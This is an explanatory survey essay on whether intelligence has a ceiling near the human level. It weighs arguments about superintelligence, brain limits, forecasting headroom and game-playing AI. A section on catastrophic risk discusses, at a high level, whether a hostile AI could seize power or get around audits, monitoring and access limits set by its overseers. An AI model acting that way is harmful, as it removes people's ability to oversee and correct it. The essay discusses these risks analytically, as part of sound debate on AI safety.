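# Is there a ceiling on intelligence near the human level? The limits of superintelligence in real-world planning

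## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

Machines already outdo people at some kinds of mental work, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far this can go. They disagree partly about a possible ceiling, a level of performance beyond which more intelligence brings no improvement. If the ceiling is near the level people have already reached, even an extraordinarily intelligent machine would do about as well as a competent person in much of real life. A much higher ceiling would mean that people have so far seen little of what good planning can do.

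Suppose a capable team runs an election campaign, manages a company, or, in the case that worries people most, tries to seize power over a country. Writers disagree about how much better a planner far more intelligent than anyone on the team would do with the same money and information. Some expect a small gain, because voters, markets and rivals are hard for anyone to predict and elaborate plans break down. Others expect a large one, because human teams overlook most of the options open to them.

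In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. In the human-led firm, the AI proposes decisions with reasons the executive can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. In the all-AI firm, the AI follows a long strategy whose merits nobody can summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that the all-AI firm would have much advantage, because business involves many people over long periods, and they think that past some point even a very able forecaster predicts no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

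Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they assume the human-led firm has all of those skills too. But they deny that long-range strategy would give AI a large further advantage. Their claim depends on how far ahead business can be predicted, which a thought experiment cannot settle.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A program that excels in only one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, does not qualify.

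*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets a demanding standard for how far a superintelligence must surpass people. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. Over ten years, 20,000 experts would supply 200,000 years of skilled labour, about as much as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation can supply. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit the comparison would not work, because people given enough time could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

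Outperforming groups of people is much harder than outperforming a lone genius. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would presumably not have reduced the work to an afternoon.

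Because the bar is set by experts with the tools of 2010, a system could clear it without surpassing the people of its own day, who would have better tools, including other AI. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see no useful sense in which AI is more "intelligent" than people who act with AI's help. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that would meet this objection, under which a system must perform as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because it raises the bar even higher. Some of the disagreement over superintelligence therefore arises because one side compares machines to experts equipped as they were in 2010 and the other compares them to people with the latest AI.

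### Intelligence as average performance

Both definitions rank minds by how well they do over many tasks. The standard mathematical version of that idea comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After reviewing the definitions that psychologists had offered, they took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. Any game, test or problem can take this form, and the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

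Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight and simple environments count for most. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score. It earns nearly everything there is to earn at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else.

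Υ has a maximum because the weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment. The agent that attains it, an idealisation called AIXI, needs more computation than any computer could perform. This maximum is a ceiling only in a formal sense, because we can't tell from it whether people score nine tenths of the maximum or a billionth.

Υ also measures expected success, so a good choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering "Yes", but the questioner has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have survived. More intelligence would not have helped, because nothing in the first twelve rounds could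 have warned the player.

Several writers object to the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the weights. The essayist Brock goes further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. If Brock is right, a single ceiling on intelligence makes no sense, though one could still ask whether each task has its own ceiling.

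Even if minds can be ranked by intelligence, it may be unclear which numerical scale to use. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress looks steady on one scale and exponential on the other. The choice of scale also affects whether a system appears to be near a ceiling. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability gains less than one percentage point and seems close to its limit, but it now runs ten times as long between mistakes.

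### Minds, tasks and power

People who say that intelligence has a ceiling may mean that no mind could be much more capable in general than a human one. They may mean that no mind could do some particular task much better than people already do. Or they may mean that capability, however great, gives only limited control over the world. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and people often treat a good argument for one as an argument for another.

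Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows how a limit in a task differs from a limit in a mind. A player who looks five moves ahead sees everything that matters, and two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old. We would learn nothing about the limits of its intelligence from these draws, because no player can do better against careful play. In chess, where looking five moves ahead is not nearly enough, the difference between the two players would be obvious at once.

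Grace uses the term "headroom" for the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none. Some tasks have little because people already get most of the value. Grace's example is the fork, which designers can still improve but could not make twice as good. Other tasks have little because they are too hard for anyone, such as predicting a system that is too chaotic. She expects more headroom where thinking time limits how fast the work gets done, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, "but it isn't obvious".

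Chance can remove headroom as completely as simplicity does. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player must call the number of heads before they settle, keeping both coins if the call is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds and earns an average of 50 cents a round. Calling at random earns about 33 cents. The rounds that the best player still loses are irreducible error, which is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor given the information it has. A player who could use a high-speed camera to work out from the spin how each coin would land could beat 50 cents. The ceiling therefore depends on both the task and the information available, and a clever enough player may look for ways to get more information.

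Even if there is a low ceiling on how much anyone can sway voters, a slight advantage in swaying them could still decide who governs. An election is close to zero-sum, in that one side's gain is the other's loss. Grace notes that a machine could beat people in such a contest without getting more out of it than people ever did. But the winner of an election gets the whole office, so if two campaigns would otherwise tie, a planner that can shift one vote in a hundred wins all of it.

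Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that power, rather than intelligence, is at stake with AI. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, thanks to accumulated knowledge and tools. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average man of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Money, allies, legal rights and the trust of others also bring power, and an AI might lack all four.

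Swedish army entrance tests offer some evidence on how much intelligence helps people succeed within one society. Barak and Edelman cite results in which male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and male doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. The men who run large organisations are evidently not the ones with the highest scores. But this is weak evidence about a far more intelligent mind, because the comparison covers a narrow band of human ability and medical schools select for academic talent in a way that companies choosing executives do not.

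### Where AI ability might stop rising

Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Ord studies the mathematics of this loop and asks what would end it. A simple model of growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the AI's capability, k sets the pace and K is the ceiling. While A is small the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. At one hundredth of the ceiling it slows growth by only 1%, and when A reaches K growth stops. Fast, steady progress in the early stages is therefore compatible with a ceiling at almost any height above.

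Ord lists six levels at which capability might saturate.

| Ceiling | What would hold ability there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face intractable problems of prediction where a system is chaotic or full of other agents. |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | With the best algorithms and hardware, a mind still has only the resources within reach. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy. |
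| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. |
| Training data | The data lack much information, especially about context and about skills that people cannot put into words. |
| Earlier limits | Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process could stall it before it meets any of the others. |

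Only the limits of intelligence itself apply to every possible mind. A new kind of chip, algorithm or source of data could lift several of the others, though perhaps not soon. None of the limits in the list refers to the human level. Training data is the most obviously connected to it, because people produced so much of what AI systems learn from. The limits of intelligence itself could also be connected to it, in tasks where chance or chaos already stops the best human performers from doing better.

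Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AIs, because software can run faster than a brain and be copied easily. They also say that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could not send signals faster than light or measure anything with perfect precision, and it would still have to wait for the results of experiments that it could not simulate. They acknowledge that these limits do little to settle particular questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. People agree that limits exist, but disagree about how far above human performance they lie, and in which tasks.

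### The two camps and the risk of catastrophe

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that the world will change radically soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. A ceiling on intelligence near the human level would refute the second claim. Ceilings on enough of the tasks that radical change depends on would slow that change, but might not affect the automation of AI research.

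Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known statement of the opposing view. The journalist Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they consider AI important and class it with electricity, the car and the internet. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they see a ceiling on performance at some tasks rather than on intelligence itself. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance in both areas is already close to the irreducible error.

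Other sceptics give different reasons. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes diminishing returns to a shortage of reliable information to reason from, and Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, says that learning gets harder the more one knows. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. Newport doubts whether engineers can build one, but does not argue that intelligence has a ceiling.

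The answer matters for catastrophic risk because it affects which defences could work. If AI cannot become much better than people at strategy and persuasion, a hostile AI would face people who were roughly its equals in the skills a takeover would most need, and who had AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman conclude that prevention and deterrence, which societies already use to restrain dangerous people, deserve more attention than they get. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour audits, monitoring and tight limits on what each system may access. If AI can become much better than people at these skills, it might find ways around such barriers that its overseers had not imagined, and safety would depend much more on its aims.

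The question also matters for policy, because a cap on how intelligent language models may become has a purpose only if no natural ceiling would stop them first. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that people from AI companies, governments and non-profit organisations debated such limits at a conference in Berkeley in October 2026.

Members of the two camps have also written together. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that they largely agree about the next few years and about what governments should do in them, but disagree about the long run. People who doubt that AI has much headroom above human intelligence can still worry about it. Grace raised many objections to the argument for catastrophe and could not see how anyone came to think extinction from AI overwhelmingly likely, but she still judged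 it a reasonable concern.

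## Whether the human brain is near a limit

If the brain were already close to the best possible thinking machine, no AI could be much more capable than a person. Some writers argue that it is, based on the brain's physics and evolution. Others argue that people can already understand anything that has an explanation, that no mind can be good at everything, or that people will always keep up with machines by using them.

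### Energy, skulls and evolution

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, or roughly 20 watts. Our ancestors' brains also needed a lot of energy for a very long time, so it is natural to suppose that evolution would have produced better brains if they had been possible.

In *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues from physics that the brain is near the practical limit of energy efficiency. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Its synapses pass on perhaps 10^14 or 10^15 signals a second. If each signal amounted to one erased bit, the brain would be using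 millions of times more energy than the physical minimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. Cannell replies that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that most of the energy is used to move signals along the wiring. A response, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects this part of Cannell's analysis.

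Even if Cannell is right, efficiency per watt doesn't determine total capability. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains, so a machine no more efficient than the brain could still be vastly bigger. Cannell's own conclusion is about the pace of progress. If engineers must use most of the possible improvement in hardware just to match the brain, little is left for a sudden leap afterwards. One reader of the post doubted this, because engineers might first find algorithms that match the brain's capabilities, regardless of how efficient the hardware is.

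Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists some biological limits on the brain that are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons need a lot of energy, send signals slowly and depend on unreliable ion channels, and as a brain gains neurons, wiring takes up a growing share of its volume. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the gains from intelligence should start to shrink at the level these limits happen to allow.

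In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg address the argument from evolution by asking why, if some change would improve people, evolution has not already made it. One possible answer is that conditions have changed. Calories were scarce when the brain evolved but are now plentiful in rich countries. Another is that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what people value. Evolution also cannot reach some designs because every intermediate step has to work. In a 2017 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky notes that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, although engineers can use steel and wheels easily enough. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, adds that humans on the African savanna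 did not need to be the best possible forecasters.

Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggests that people may be about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Culture changes much faster than genes do, so a species that became just clever enough to build cities would build them long before it evolved to be much cleverer. The argument is not conclusive, since people had modern skulls for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and something other than brainpower may have held them back. Still, the first species clever enough to start a civilisation would be the cleverest so far however low that threshold was, so our being the cleverest does not show that we are near a limit.

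The comparison with chimpanzees also counts against a limit near the human level. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sotala, following Yudkowsky, argues that each further gain in ability cannot always have required exponentially more brain, because a fourfold increase would then have added very little ability. These arguments don't establish how far intelligence could rise above the human level, but they remove the main reason for thinking that evolution stopped at a peak.

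### Ten bits per second

The brain is slow in some respects. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks that involve typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people perform all of them at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate is how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but the force of the keypress does not.

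*The transmission sense of information* (2008) calculates the information rate of a fast touch typist, who types 120 words a minute at 4.5 letters per word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.3 bits.

(120 / 60) × 4.5 × 1.3 = 11.7 bits per second

The same paper describes a single insect neuron that conveys about 80 bits per second about a changing stimulus. Zheng and Meister compare the 10 bits with the billion or so that the human senses take in every second. They suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call. If so, better equipment will not remove the bottleneck, because it is in the person.

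A machine need not have this bottleneck. But the rate doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves supplies log₂ 30, or about 5 bits, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. The measurements show that a mind could act much faster than a human does, but not how much better its decisions could be.

Slow communication may even have helped human intelligence. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher cited by Genewein and colleagues, argues that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can communicate so little. Machines with fast connections might never need such models and so might never develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human material seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but they are not sure this is enough.

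### What people can understand in principle

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. He bases this claim on an analogy with computers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so no superior kind of computer could compute more. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds, and that a supposedly higher being could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with machines.

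Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one is made of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Deutsch's argument, if correct, is an objection only to the third kind, because it rules out thoughts that people could never follow, even with unlimited time.

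Speed matters in planning because real plans have deadlines. A processor carries out a billion simple operations in less than a second. A person with pencil and paper, doing one operation a second without sleep, would take almost 32 years and, at one slip per thousand operations, would make about a million mistakes. The person could understand every step, but a general who needed 32 years to understand the enemy's plan would be too late to counter it. Speed is also part of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence.

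Universality also does not guarantee that a good plan has a short explanation. If the rivals of Barak and Edelman's all-AI firm needed a few centuries to understand its strategy, being able to understand it eventually would help them little. Deutsch can reply that people would use computers to work faster and catch errors. The argument then depends on how well people and machines work together, which universality does not settle.

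### The "no free lunch" theorem

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem in support.

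David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. Imagine an algorithm that searches a finite set of options for good ones, where a function f gives each option its value. After m tries, without repeats, the algorithm has seen a list of values d. For any two such algorithms a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. On average over all functions, then, every algorithm is equally likely to turn up any given list of values, including the good ones. The cleverest search does no better than a blind one.

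Coin tosses illustrate the reason. Suppose a predictor sees the first two of three tosses and guesses the third. Each possible pair of first tosses can be followed by heads or tails, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences.

The theorem is true, but it gives every sequence equal weight, and nearly all long sequences are noise. Fewer than one in a million of the possible sequences of a thousand coin tosses can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Someone who thought all sequences equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give tails an even chance on the next toss. The real world is full of regularities, and a mind that finds more of them does better.

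Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, which is a point-by-point reply to Chollet, uses a series of predictors to show what "more general" can mean in such a world. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from what it has seen. After M heads and N tails it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 1001/1002 chance of heads on the next toss. On the 73% coin, it does about as well as the specialised rule within a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could run,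 would learn any pattern that a compact program can generate. On a truly random coin, none of these methods does much worse than guessing.

People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule but less general than Solomonoff induction, so a system could be more general than people. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments, reflects the same idea.

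In the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel admits that the theorem covers all possibilities regardless of how likely they are, and he relies on a looser principle from evolution. He imagines an organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that nobody could build such an organism, because adapting to one environment usually reduces fitness in others. He thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. In his view, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers, and specialists would outcompete any generalist that tried.

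Trade-offs of this kind are real, but they are unavoidable only for a design that is already as good as it can be. A reader of Hoel's essay points out that people may be far from that point, and that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite such trade-offs. The reader adds that software can temporarily reshape itself for a task, which an orca cannot do. Superintelligence also requires much less than Hoel's examples suggest, since a machine could beat people at nearly everything without playing perfect Go.

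Hoel first published the essay in July 2017, when networks trained on one task were notoriously bad at others, and treated this weakness as evidence for the principle. In a later note, Hoel grants that single systems now do well at many tasks and expects AI with human-like generality within a lifetime, but still holds that true superintelligence is impossible.

### People and their tools

Chollet also argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and science. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly claim that biology does not constrain human ability, because people absorb new technology into what they can do. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI. They accept that people are slow, and that in chess the human in a human-AI team can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves. But they think speed rarely matters. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear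 reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

The chess example is awkward for this view. A player who copies an engine's moves is stronger only in the sense that the player and engine win together. If business strategy were like chess, managers with AI would do as well as AI alone, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard nobody would have fallen behind. But the managers would be approving plans they could not judge. The use of tools affects who has power, but it is weak evidence about how good the best plan could be.

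Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people are already close to the irreducible error in forecasting and some kinds of persuasion. The AI Futures Project accepts that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level, partly because there is no single human level. The best performer in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, and better tools raise the record again. Professional pundits might have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting in 1980, individual superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. On this view, treating the current record as the limit is like concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because that is the fastest runner's top speed.

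Broken records are weaker evidence than this argument suggests, because records also fall in a sport that is close to its limit, only by smaller margins. If a talent followed the normal curve, the best of 100 people would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. An 8,000-fold increase in population, from a million to eight billion, would add only 1.5 standard deviations to the record. The AI Futures Project believes that talent has a longer tail than the normal curve, but it concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. Its argument is best taken as a challenge to show where the limit is, which requires studying particular tasks.

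### How much ability helps among people

Chollet also argued that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with extraordinary IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, by Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023), seems to support Chollet. It matched the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on army entrance tests. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed flat, at about one standard deviation over the mean, and the best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

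The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth appears to offer evidence against a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. The study began in the United States in the early 1970s and has followed over 5,000 exceptionally gifted young people. Sotala reports some of its results, comparing the bottom and top quarters of the most able 1%.

| Outcome | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
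|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | not given | 0.4% | 3% |
| Patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

In an even more select group, about the top one in 10,000 in ability, 19% had earned patents. These results show no sign of a threshold beyond which more ability stops helping.

The two findings are compatible, because the Swedish researchers measured the ability of top earners, while the American researchers followed very able people to see what became of them. Suppose that people with one-in-10,000 ability were ten times as likely as everyone else to reach the best-paid 1%. They would still make up only about one in a thousand of that group, too few to change its average much. A flat average among top earners shows that luck, family and other qualities matter a great deal at the top, but it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay. The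 American results also have weaknesses. Universities, like the medical schools in the Swedish comparison of doctors and executives, select for academic talent, and children identified as gifted may get extra opportunities as a result.

We can't learn from either study what lies above the human range. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments. A new mental ability that needed ten separate genes, each present in half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for evolution to build it up. Geniuses therefore have much the same mental machinery as everyone else. It would have been a mistake to infer from the cleverest chimpanzees, which have never built a rocket, that no primate could walk on the Moon.

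Chollet's evidence would also look the same whether or not a far greater mind could achieve a great deal. As Yudkowsky says, it is easy to imagine a world where a mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, gets an enormous amount done, and von Neumann is exactly as impressive as he was in ours. This reply refutes the claim that human variation reveals a ceiling, but it gives no positive evidence that the ceiling is high.

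### What a digital mind could do differently

Better evidence may come from asking which human limits a computer would lack. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What a machine could do | How people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Language models already take in several books in seconds. | A reader needs hours for one book. |
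| Speed of thought | More computing power can speed up a single line of reasoning or run many lines in parallel. | Nobody can speed up neurons much. |
| Memory | Working memory could be far larger, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet. | People can keep only a few things in mind at once. |
| Change of hardware | A program could move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running. | A person keeps one brain for life. |
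| Copying | Exact copies would include everything the original had learned, and could start, stop and resume as needed. | Every child has to learn from the beginning. |
| Shared experience | Copies could exchange full records of what they had done, or even the raw learning signal. | People have to put what they know into words. |

The ability to copy AI systems may matter most in practice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth lasted another decade, there could be enough computing power to run ten billion AIs for each one running today. They caution that the individual copies would not be more intelligent, although a large organisation of them might be.

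How much an organisation of copies would gain depends on how well it can pool what its members know. People do this badly. Yudkowsky recalls a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. One game proves little, but it fits the idea that a crowd wastes much of its brainpower when its members have to communicate in ordinary language. Copies that shared their learning directly would waste less, though watching a recording of someone else's decisions does not always teach as much as making them.

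Faster thinking would not speed everything up in proportion. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. Someone who expected them to spend much more time waiting for computers might guess five times. Either way, they would be far ahead of their unaccelerated colleagues, and the gain would come entirely from removing a limit on the brain's speed, which is unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

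### Simulation and pattern recognition

The advantages in the table would make little difference to strategy unless an AI could turn them into better judgement. Sotala tries to show how it could by dividing human expertise into the skills of recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next.

According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whose research Sotala uses, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because working memory can hold no more. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. Sotala suggests that an AI could also investigate many sides of a question at once, with one process following the whole problem while others work on the details, whereas a person who turns to a detail may lose track of the main question.

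As an example of a good simulation, Klein describes a professor who predicted the course of the Polish economy after socialism fairly well from only three factors, inflation, unemployment and the rate of foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation and relied mostly on their ideology. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. With an explicit model, one could add the government's caution as a fourth factor and try again. Sotala concludes that a modest increase in the number of factors may improve predictions considerably. Superforecasters' results offer some support, because their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' at 100 days, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors.

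The same evidence can be read less hopefully, because if three factors were enough to get most of the Polish economy right, the next thousand may add very little. The professor is also a single success that Klein picked out afterwards. More computer memory does not automatically give a mind more working memory, either. Sotala notes that people's working memories may differ because some people are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which would be a matter of better algorithms.

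Pattern recognition lets an expert see at once what to do. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire hardly reacted, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed because of a basement fire that nobody had suspected. Experts acquire this intuition only where cues are reliable and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots have both. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts often do not, and years of experience may leave them little better than novices.

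Sotala points out that the cues available in a field depend on who is looking, so a field that seems to lack reliable cues may not be a hard ceiling. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Predicting how individuals will behave could change in a similar way. With a simple model and little data, researchers have already used people's Facebook "likes" to draw up personality profiles slightly more accurate than those from their friends. An AI could test its expectations about people against the vast record of online conversations before it had dealt with anyone. It would still need new observations to learn how people would react to something they had never encountered.

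## How far machines exceed people in games, text prediction and mathematics

The physics and evolution of the brain do not settle how much better than people a machine could be at a given task. Games, text prediction and mathematics are good tests because success is easy to measure and people had a long head start. They also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that machines' victories in games mislead people about what AI could do elsewhere.

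### Checkers, chess and Go

Checkers (draughts) has an exact ceiling. *Checkers Is Solved* (Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2007) proved that two perfect players always draw, using computers that had worked on the problem on and off for 18 years. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had come very close to this ceiling without computer help. He was world champion for much of the second half of the twentieth century and lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Even a perfect player could have hoped for little more than draws against him.

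Deep Blue only narrowly beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but no grandmaster today would expect to win a match against a good program on a phone. In Go, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely by playing against itself. It won by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years without discovering how much better it could be played.

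The size of the games explains part of the difference. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, chess has roughly 10^44 or 10^45, and Go has about 2 × 10^170. A dedicated person can learn most of what matters in checkers, but not in chess or Go. Business and politics are more complicated than Go, which might leave even more room above human performance, but a problem can also be so big that machines make little progress on it either.

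Chess programs may now be near a ceiling that is far above the human level. When the best of them play each other from the usual starting position, they draw nearly every game, so organisers of computer tournaments start them from lopsided positions to get some decisive results.

### Elo ratings and diminishing returns

Chess players measure such differences with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

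E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. In a hundred games that could mean 98 wins and two draws. The real gap is about this large. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and the best programs have ratings of around 3,600, though on separate lists that are only loosely comparable with human ratings.

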